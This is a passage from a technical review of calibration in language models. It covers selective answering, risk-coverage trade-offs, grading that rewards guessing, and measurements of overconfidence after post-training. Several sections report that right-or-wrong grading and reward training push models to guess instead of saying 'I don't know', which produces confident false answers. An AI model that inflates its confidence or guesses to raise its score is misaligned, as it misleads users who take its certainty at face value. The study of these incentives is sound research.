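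Their experiments support the conclusion better than the theorem does. They ran ten passes of DPO on a post-trained Mistral-7B that initially gave 1,615 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence on 22,267 factual questions. That number was 1,630 after one pass, 2,409 after eight, and 2,137 after ten. The average gap between the top two logits grew from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the tenth, and ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410. Prolonged DPO can therefore make a model more overconfident, but most of this model's confident errors were present before the experiment, and their number did not always rise with the gap. On Qwen3-8B, whose next-token probabilities were more spread out at the start, the gap stayed near 2.20. Nothing in the theorem exempts Qwen, so the growth in Mistral must depend on something besides the slope of the loss.

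## Why accuracy and answer rate trade off

A model that declines the questions it is least sure about gives fewer right answers, but a larger share of its answers are right. Chow (1957) studied this trade-off in machines that read printed characters, giving separate weights to correct readings, errors and rejected characters and looking for the best system under those weights. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting a character and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this the risk-coverage trade-off.

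A selective classifier consists of a model that produces an answer and a selection function that decides whether to release it, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system by its coverage, which is the answer rate, and its selective risk, which for simple right-or-wrong scoring is the share of released answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold falls gives the risk-coverage curve. Plotting the accuracy of released answers instead of risk flips the curve upside down.

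Token probabilities can serve as the confidence score. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that the average log-probability of an answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a one-billion-parameter model. A developer could therefore set a threshold for this average outside the model and suppress any answer that falls below it.

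### The threshold rule

Where the threshold belongs depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when confidence *c* is greater than the threshold *t*, so the best policy is to answer in those cases and decline otherwise. A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

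The same rule applies if a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and declining earns *t*. These are the earlier scores multiplied by 1 − *t*, plus *t*, which changes the size of the differences between policies but not how the policies rank.

Some users cannot quantify how bad an error is. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two other ways to set the threshold. Users can set a maximum error rate among released answers and answer as many questions as that allows, or set a minimum answer rate and make as few errors as possible at that rate.

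### A test with 100 questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions in five bands of 20. The model's chance of being right is 95% in the first band, 80% in the second, then 60%, 40% and 20%, and its confidence equals these chances. If it answers every question, it will get 19, 16, 12, 8 and 4 right in the five bands on average. The table shows what happens as the model declines more questions, starting with the hardest. Since there are 100 questions, the number of right answers is also the overall accuracy in percent.

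| Bands answered | Answer rate | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 59 | 41 | 59% | 18 | −64 | −310 |
| Top four | 80% | 55 | 25 | 69% | 30 | −20 | −170 |
| Top three | 60% | 47 | 13 | 78% | 34 | 8 | −70 |
| Top two | 40% | 35 | 5 | 87.5% | 30 | 20 | −10 |
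| Top one | 20% | 19 | 1 | 95% | 18 | 16 | 10 |

Overall accuracy falls from 59% to 19% down the table, while accuracy when answering rises from 59% to 95%. Adding a band always adds some right answers, but it lowers accuracy when answering if the new questions are harder than those the model already answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the third band raises the score because it adds 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, yet it lowers accuracy when answering from 87.5% to 78%. Neither accuracy figure identifies the best policy, which depends on the penalty. It is best to answer three bands with a penalty of 1, two with a penalty of 3, and one with a penalty of 9, as the threshold rule predicts.

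A user who tolerates errors in at most 15% of answers would choose the top two bands, and one who needs answers to at least 60% of the questions would choose the top three.

All five rows describe the same model with the same knowledge, so a difference in either accuracy figure between two real models may mean only that they decline to answer at different confidence thresholds. The SimpleQA results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet give one point on each model's curve, so they don't show which model would have been more accurate at the same answer rate.

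The best curve a model could have comes from an imaginary selector that knows which answers are right and releases those first. For a model that gets a fraction *a* of all questions right, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the limit on accuracy when answering at answer rate *r*:

$$\text{highest accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \le a \\ a/r & \text{if } r > a \end{cases}$$

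With *a* at 59%, this limit is 98% at an answer rate of 60%, where the example model reaches 78%. The model already ranks the bands perfectly, so the whole shortfall comes from uncertainty within each band. Only more knowledge, or a better signal of which answers are wrong, would reduce it.

Safety refusals don't follow this curve because they aren't based on the model's confidence. If a safety rule removed four questions from each band, the answer rate would be 80% and overall accuracy would drop to 47%, but accuracy when answering would stay at 59%. Declining the hardest band gives the same answer rate but raises accuracy when answering to 69%. If the safety rule removed the easiest band instead, accuracy when answering would fall to 50%. A lower answer rate therefore raises accuracy when answering only to the extent that the model would have got the missing questions wrong.

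### What miscalibration does to the curve

Suppose post-training raises the model's confidence in the five bands to 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% without changing its answers. If the model follows the rule and each error loses 1 point, it now answers every question, because every confidence is above 50%, and its score falls from 34 to 18. If each error loses 3 points, it answers the questions in four bands and its score falls from 20 to −20.

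The curve has not changed. A threshold between 80% and 90% again selects the top three bands, and one between 90% and 95% selects the top two. Rabanser and Papernot note that any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the answers given at each answer rate, and therefore their accuracy, unchanged. Such miscalibration is harmless to anyone with enough labelled questions to find the new threshold, but it harms users who read the confidence as the probability that an answer is correct.

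The damage is worse when the model is nearly certain of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose it becomes 99% confident on both the 20% band and the 95% band, while its confidence on the other three is accurate. Of its 40 most confident answers, 23 are now right. That is 57.5%, down from 87.5% and slightly below the 59% it would get by answering everything. If each error loses 1 point, the best score at any threshold falls from 34 to 22. Order-preserving recalibration cannot help, because both bands have the same confidence. Confident errors also occur in practice, as in the Mistral-7B that Huang and colleagues trained further with DPO.

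Overconfidence that varies by subject falls between these two cases. If answers given 90% confidence are correct 85% of the time on history questions but 60% of the time on law questions, no single threshold suits both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

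Temperature scaling may seem safe here because it preserves the order of the options within a question. But it need not preserve the order of confidence between questions that have more than two options. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four possible labels:

| | Probabilities of the four labels | Confidence at temperature 0.3 | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 3 |
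|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 45%, 40%, 10%, 5% | 59% | 45% | 33% |
| Image B | 20%, 20%, 40%, 20% | 77% | 40% | 30% |
| Image C | 30%, 38%, 26%, 6% | 57.5% | 38% | 30% |

Ranked by confidence, the order at temperature 1 is A, B, C. At 0.3 it is B, A, C, because lowering the temperature favours an answer with a large lead over the second choice, and A's first label leads its second by only five percentage points. At 3 the order is A, C, B, with C ahead of B by a fraction of a point. Temperature can't change the order when there are only two options, because confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps the gaps in order.

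The same calculation applies to reward training in the idealised case where a single temperature can undo it, so this training could slightly change which questions a threshold selects.

Temperature scaling usually changes the ranking of predictions only slightly. Rabanser and Papernot tested three image classifiers on photographs from 100 categories and found that temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the distance to the ideal curve largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because it changes which predictions rank highest. Histogram binning can improve ECE while making selection worse, because it gives every score within a wide interval the same value, and the tied answers can no longer be ranked against each other.

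### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Test designers partly determine the threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests set it at zero. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first half of their paper, Kalai and colleagues explain why a base model has low confidence on some questions. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. They prove a lower bound on the error rate of base models for such facts, and its main term is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The bound does not apply to a system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know".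 Such a system would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly.

Post-training could thus remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues say the errors persist because of how researchers grade models. Under binary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A test-taker always gives at least one possible answer some chance of being right, so guessing that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. If the question asks for someone's birthday, even a random date has an expected score of 1/365. In the 100-question example, a model that answers everything gets 59 points, and one that declines the two hardest bands gets 47, although it makes 28 fewer errors.

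Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks treat answers of "I don't know". Nine of them marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a software patch passes a set of checks. The tenth, WildBench, has another language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another hallucination test would change little while most of the prominent tests reward guessing.

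The proof is about the best way to take a test and does not establish that existing models guess because of benchmarks. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Any effect must come through developers, who choose training methods by their benchmark scores or use the same right-or-wrong signal as a reward. IBM engineer Chris Hay, on a podcast quoted by the company's online magazine IBM Think, compared reinforcement learning to handing out a cookie for each right answer, which leaves no reward for "I don't know".

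The formula for the optimum of reward training shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose the model is initially equally likely to answer a question from the 20% band or to say "I don't know". The expected reward is 0.2 for answering and 0 for abstaining. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the probability of answering by *e*<sup>1</sup>, or 2.72, and the probability of abstaining by 1. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of "I don't know" falls from 50% to 27%. If a wrong answer scored −1, the expected reward for answering would be −0.6, and the probability of "I don't know" would rise to 95%. The reward affects the answer rate through the same mechanism that sharpens the token probabilities.

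### Stated confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, *t*, to the instructions of existing tests. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. The instructions would also include the scoring rule: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. They suggest targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. (The paper lists the penalty at 75% as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) With a target of zero, mistakes lose no points, as in ordinary grading, and the prompt could request a best guess.

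Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the threshold in the prompt is new. Without a stated threshold, no single policy is best. In the 100-question table, a model that answers everything scores highest when errors carry no penalty, and one that answers only two bands scores highest when errors lose 3 points each. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can adjust and do best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without needing token probabilities or having to sum them over the many wordings of one answer.

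The choice of target is arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues concede that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which depends on the user and the application. They argue that an arbitrary but explicit target at least makes the grading objective. They also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories, which don't account for the size of an error or for answers that hedge or leave out a doubtful detail.

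Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, said on the same podcast as Hay that a model which says "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either. The proposed scoring already accounts for this by giving such a model zero, which the example model can beat at every target in the table. But the margin shrinks from 34 points at a target of 50% to 10 at 90%, so at strict targets a model can gain little by answering and lose a lot by answering badly.

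A deeper limit is that many wrong answers are not random guesses. As an example, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites the human misconceptions that models reproduce on TruthfulQA. A model that is 95% confident in a popular myth will repeat it at any target below 95%. Kalai and colleagues list copying errors from the training text as a separate cause of wrong answers, along with being bad at a task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Penalties discourage an error only if the model is less confident on that question than on those it gets right.

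Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose a milder reform that leaves benchmark scores alone and reports a calibration score beside them. They regard the two reforms as compatible. Their version would expose overconfidence, but abstaining would still lower a model's headline accuracy score, so the incentive to guess would remain. Changing pre-training instead would be riskier. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong next token might have undesirable side effects, because researchers do not fully understand why ordinary log loss works so well.

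### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A stated target can improve a model's decisions only if the model applies it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models with stated targets. The models abstained more as the target rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored lower than a model that never answered.

Moon ran a more detailed test on 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from three stages of post-training. At a target of 75%, all 12 scored below zero, the score for never answering. The prompt's wording affected how often the models abstained much more than the target did. They abstained on 20% of questions on average when the prompt stated only the scoring rule, and on 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply with just an answer or "I abstain". With that line, raising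 the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

The models might have failed because they could not judge how likely they were to be correct. To test this, Moon showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31, yet their abstention rates on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points when the target increased from 50% to 90%.

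Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some conditions. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, read the probability of its reply, recalibrated that probability on labelled questions, and released only the answers whose recalibrated probability was above the target. As the target rose from 50% to 75% and 90%, the answer rate fell from 46% to 17% and 4%, while accuracy when answering rose from 71% to 82% and 89%. This clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at the 50% target, but at 75% the difference was too small to show which was better. The method also depended on having suitable labels. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, which covers both more and less popular subjects, the answers released at the 75% target scored worse than answering nothing.

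Moon also trained Olmo 3 7B to follow stated targets. A version trained at targets of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at an unseen target of 30%, where it should have answered more. After training on four targets, the answer rate fell as the target rose, from 64% at a target of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. The behaviour was still fragile, and asking the model to reply in a few words raised its answer rate at the 75% target to 93%.

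These results weaken the hope that a sentence in the prompt is enough, but they do not refute the argument about incentives. No developer had trained the 12 original models to maximise scores under stated targets, and Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models would follow such targets. The results also make a high abstention rate hard to interpret, because a model may abstain simply because it is offered the option, without weighing its chance of being right.

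## What developers measured before and after post-training

Anthropic and OpenAI published the two comparisons that drew attention to how post-training affects calibration. Anthropic's 2022 comparison is a side experiment in a paper mostly about base models. OpenAI's 2023 comparison is a pair of plots in its GPT-4 report.

### Anthropic's base models

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The questions had lettered options and came from every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, and from four other sets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. The largest models were well calibrated on most of these questions. They were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, which draws on popular misconceptions, probably because the correct answer was listed among the options.

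Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt contained five worked examples instead of none. Three years later, Nakkiran and colleagues found no clear effect of size, but they tested newer models and measured agreement among sampled answers, so the two results do not directly conflict. Across the BIG-bench tasks, calibration did not noticeably correlate with accuracy, so a model could correctly estimate how often it would fail on a hard task.

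Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. It was worse in BIG-bench's default format, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out the whole answer. It also got much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, even with 20 worked examples in the prompt, and its accuracy on MMLU fell sharply. "None of the above" requires a model to judge whether any of the listed answers is right, rather than only compare them with each other. That is closer to what a model must do when it decides whether to abstain.

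The same model did better when the researchers showed it one proposed answer at a time and asked whether the answer was true or false. Its probabilities were then accurate except near 0 and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### One temperature for three tests

The paper's only test of a post-trained model is what Kadavath and colleagues describe as a quick experiment, reported in one paragraph and a figure. They tested a model that Anthropic had trained from the same base models, using RLHF to make it helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor on all three sets of questions they plotted, but dividing the logits by 2.5 in each case largely fixed the problem.

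The shared temperature suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount on each test. The researchers were not surprised by the sharpening itself. They pointed to earlier Anthropic work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of post-training, so the success of a temperature adjustment in 2022 is weak evidence that one would work on current models. The experiment also covered only one training recipe, which combined helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not include a version trained only to be helpful, so readers cannot estimate from it how much the safety data contributed.

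### The two GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains reliability diagrams for the base and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI took the logprob of each of the options A, B, C and D, so each question contributes four probabilities to the bins. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. The post-trained model's ECE is 0.074, and OpenAI writes in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

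These values may look small beside the ECEs in other studies, which usually count only the model's top answer. Kadavath and colleagues note that this gives a larger value than counting all the options. If OpenAI computed its ECE from the bins in the plots, the difference is about a factor of two. For example, if the leading letter's probability is 0.15 too high, the other three must be 0.15 too low in total, because the four add up to 1. If each of the three is too low, the four gaps add up to 0.30 and average 0.075. An ECE of 0.074 over all four letters would therefore correspond to roughly 0.15 for top answers alone.

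In an appendix, OpenAI compared the model's accuracy before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection. The average barely changed, but scores on some individual exams rose or fell by more than ten percentage points.

| Measurement | Base GPT-4 | GPT-4 after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on a subset of MMLU | 0.007 | 0.074 |
| Average accuracy on 28 exams and exam sections | 73.7% | 74.0% |
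| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AMC 12, a school mathematics contest | 20.0% | 32.0% |

After RLHF, accuracy rose on 13 of the 28 exams and fell on 15. Much of this change could be due to chance. For example, the AMC 12 has only 25 questions, and the model answered three more correctly after RLHF. OpenAI concluded that RLHF does not substantially alter the base model's capability.

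Pure sharpening would produce this combination of stable accuracy and worse calibration, but the accuracy and calibration comparisons measure different things. For the exams, OpenAI had the model write an explanation, sampled at temperature 0.3, and took the answer letter from that. The calibration plots use the probabilities of the letters themselves. OpenAI did not publish the accuracy of both versions on the MMLU subset, which would have been a more direct check.

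Post-training did change accuracy on TruthfulQA. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI reported a large improvement after RLHF, though it had not checked the RLHF data for questions from that test. At least for common misconceptions, the training seems to have changed which answer the model rated most probable, and adjusting the temperature cannot reverse that.

### Missing details in the GPT-4 comparison

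OpenAI did not say how many questions the plots were based on. The number was probably not small, because on 100 questions even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of a few hundredths by chance, several times the base model's 0.007. The report also doesn't include the prompts for the two versions. Different prompts could account for part of the gap, since Kim and Kang later found that the text before an answer can turn apparent underconfidence into overconfidence.

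The second plot is labeled "ppo", short for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF. The model had also gone through SFT, and there is no plot of the model after SFT alone, so the loss of calibration could have come from either stage or both.

OpenAI added safety-related prompts to the RLHF stage, along with classifiers built from GPT-4 that compared each response with a written set of rules. The classifiers rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. OpenAI published no calibration plot for a version trained without this data, so the difference between its two plots reflects all of post-training and cannot be attributed to safety tuning alone. It also did not report whether a single temperature, as in Anthropic's test, would have brought the post-training plot back to the diagonal.

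The GPT-4 plots became better known than Anthropic's test. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) traces the first observation of poor calibration after preference tuning to the plots, although Anthropic had published its test a year before they appeared.

### Disputed readings of the plots

According to its caption, the second plot's horizontal axis is based on logprobs, not on confidence stated by GPT-4. Some readers thought OpenAI had asked the model how sure it was, and that RLHF had taught it to exaggerate because raters like confident answers. That preference could still have affected the training, but the plot is not evidence that the model had learned to overstate its confidence in words.

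Others argued that the result was harmless, because users always want the most likely answer, and a model that gives it will look badly calibrated on such a plot. Critics replied that accurate probabilities were worth having, and that RLHF removes the incentive for them even on plain factual questions.

The formula for the optimum of reward training supports both points, but neither side could tell from the plots whether GPT-4's reward had also favoured some wrong answers, because such a reward and ordinary sharpening both lower the accuracy of high-confidence answers. A temperature fitted on some of the questions and applied to the rest would provide a test. If large gaps between confidence and accuracy remained in particular subjects, uniform sharpening could not be the whole explanation.

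One commentator noticed that the post-trained model was much better calibrated on answer letters it gave probabilities of 10–40% than on those it gave 60–90%. The commentator thought a preference for saying the best answer did not explain this difference, but partial sharpening can explain it. For example, with β at 0.2 and a reward based on correctness, training turns calibrated probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% into 59%, 27%, 11% and 3%. The leading option's probability is then 19 percentage points too high, while the two that end up between 10% and 40% are only 3 and 9 points too low.

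A model trained to imitate human writing can be well calibrated on exam questions, as in the first plot, even though people are often badly calibrated. The probabilities it assigns to the answer letters reflect which answers follow such questions in text, regardless of how sure the writers sound, and exam questions usually appear with the right answer.

### Confidence after written reasoning

OpenAI's method works when the model answers immediately. A reasoning model first writes a chain of reasoning *r*, and the probability of its final answer *y* then depends on that text as well as on the question *x*. The probability of giving the answer at all is an average over every chain the model might have written:

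$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose that 70% of a model's chains of thought support answer A and 30% support B, and that after each chain the model assigns 99% probability to the answer the chain supports. The token probability for that answer is 99% every time, even when the answer is B. But the model's overall probability of answering A, across all chains, is about 70%. If A is right on 70% of such questions, the overall probability is well calibrated and the token probability is far too high.

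In the arithmetic experiment by Ma and colleagues, only 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were right. If the model was overconfident throughout, its answer tokens had an average probability of about 97%.

Kadavath and colleagues found a related effect when they trained base models to score their own chance of being able to answer a question. The score for an obscure question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013 was 18%. It rose to 78%, as it should, when the prompt included the Wikipedia article with the answer. For school mathematics problems, adding correct worked solutions to the prompt raised the score, and adding solutions to unrelated problems lowered it. The model's own failed attempts produced a lower score than correct solutions did, but it was still too high. The score came from an extra output added to the network, so it is only indirect evidence about the probabilities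 of answer tokens.

A researcher can estimate the overall probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, as Wei and colleagues did with o1-preview. If the true value is 70%, ten samples give a standard error of 14 percentage points, and 100 samples reduce it to 5. Sampling 1,000 questions 100 times each takes 100,000 reasoned answers, whereas the method behind the GPT-4 plots needs only one reading of the letter probabilities per question.

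It takes less compute to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. When Kadavath and colleagues did this with their largest base model, the answers it rated more than 50% likely to be true were right far more often than its answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, calibration was poor and most of the probabilities were close to 50%. Including several of the model's other attempts in the prompt helped with short answers, but helped less with code and mathematical reasoning. The researchers also warned that their methods might work less well on models trained with RLHF.

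### Outside access to token probabilities

An outside researcher can check a commercial model's token probabilities only if the developer's interface returns them, as OpenAI's did for several years. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and the larger GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Because these answers all have the same confidence, no threshold can separate the doubtful ones from the rest. OpenAI has not released the base versions of these models, so the result doesn't show how much of the certainty came from post-training.

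Access to logprobs has been much more limited for OpenAI's reasoning models. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that none of them had returned logprobs since o1-preview. According to OpenAI's programming guide *Using GPT-6*, a request must leave out logprobs and temperature unless it sets the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they can't return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but many people use them with it, so a test in that mode would measure them under different conditions.

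Even with reasoning turned off, an interface may return too few logprobs to reproduce the GPT-4 plots. Users in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, tested several OpenAI models this way. GPT-5.1 returned the logprobs of up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while the same request to GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The chosen token's logprob is enough to compute an ECE for top answers, but reproducing the GPT-4 plots requires the probabilities of all four letters.

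Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* in July 2025 that Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, would return the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, then stopped working and returned an error saying the model did not support it. One of them also lost it on Gemini 2.5. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt could still get token probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, and asked Google whether this was a bug or deliberate.

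Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its logits. If the developer has also released the base model and the versions between training stages, a researcher can repeat OpenAI's comparison after each stage, with matched prompts and a known number of questions.

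## Experiments on open models: which training stage changes calibration

In most experiments on open models, post-trained versions are more overconfident than their base models, but the results conflict on which training stage is responsible. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made calibration worse in one experiment and much better in another. The estimated effect of reinforcement learning ranges from almost none to a 37% increase in confident errors.

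### Instruction data for LLaMA-7B

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that varied the training stages separately. The researchers started from LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and used SFT to train it on one of two sets of general instructions with example answers. The first set, Alpaca, contained 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 tasks written by people. The second, OpenAssistant, supplied 11,000 examples written by volunteers. The researchers cut the sets to the same size and trained for three passes.

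The experiments measured the model's confidence in a single token on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, giving the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing the answer letter on MMLU. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generally raised expected calibration error (ECE), while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, and calibration got worse with each pass over the data. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA-7B after one pass, but its ECE then rose quickly. By contrast, longer pre-training of the Pythia base models on a large and varied body of text generally lowered ECE or kept it low.

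This fits the theory that log loss preserves calibration until repeated passes over a small dataset start to raise the loss on held-out text. Zhu and colleagues think Alpaca harms calibration more because its synthetic answers are more alike than the volunteers'. They tested only one dataset of each kind, so some other difference between the two could be the cause.

The experiments also included LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, further passes often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

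For RLHF, they trained a reward model on responses that GPT-4 had ranked, and then trained the Alpaca model against it for three passes. ECE did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration, because they used LoRA for this stage too, and LoRA had already limited the damage from SFT. Also, the reward applied to open-ended replies of up to 128 tokens, so the training did not act directly on the probabilities of answer letters.

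### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. They used 22,267 factual questions from PopQA, which is built from database entries and includes many obscure subjects, and TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote. Each model gave its most likely answer, and the researchers measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. Each cell in the table shows the figure for the base model first, then the post-trained one.

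| Model | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because post-trained models give more answers, both right and wrong, with high confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the number of confident right answers rose from 1,406 to 4,996. The third column accounts for this. If the confidence score were calibrated, at most 5% of the high-confidence answers would be wrong. All five base models met that standard, but none of the post-trained models did.

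The paper's counts conflict, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. In a breakdown by question set, Qwen3-8B made 92 confident errors before post-training and 924 after, a tenfold rise instead of a 35-fold one. Post-training also raises accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points in the breakdown, but lowers it by 8 to 11 points in every pair in the main comparison. The paper does not explain this discrepancy in accuracy, which matters because a fall in accuracy raises the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stays the same. In the breakdown, 6% to 15% of the post-trained models' confident answers were wrong, which is still above 5% but by a smaller margin.

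The grading could also have exaggerated the effect. A program marked an answer correct only if it matched a recorded name for the right answer, so "I don't know" counted as wrong. Post-trained models often use stock phrases to decline questions, and the tokens in those phrases can have very high probabilities, so a declined question could have counted as a confident error.

Two checks suggest that this was rare. Two annotators examined 500 confident errors and classified 493 as clear factual falsehoods. In a separate test on confident answers, four post-trained models declined or hedged in at most 0.8% of cases when not specifically instructed to. But both checks cover only answers with at least 95% confidence, so declined questions below that level could still have lowered the post-trained models' measured accuracy and raised their ECE. The paper does not report an answer rate.

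### Model weights and the chat format

Post-training changes both a model's weights and how people use it. Researchers usually test a base model with plain text and a post-trained model in a chat format, which marks each speaker's turn. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the format, Huang and colleagues also tested three post-trained models without the chat format.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format | Share of the increase left without the chat format |
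|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |

They concluded that the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Judged by the number of errors each change added, that is barely true for Mistral-7B and false for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. Ratios support the claim better. In Mistral-7B, the new weights multiplied the errors by 13.7 and the chat format multiplied them by a further 1.9. The factors were 4.1 and 2.4 in Qwen3-8B, and 6.0 and 5.9 in Llama-3-8B, where the weights and the format mattered about equally.

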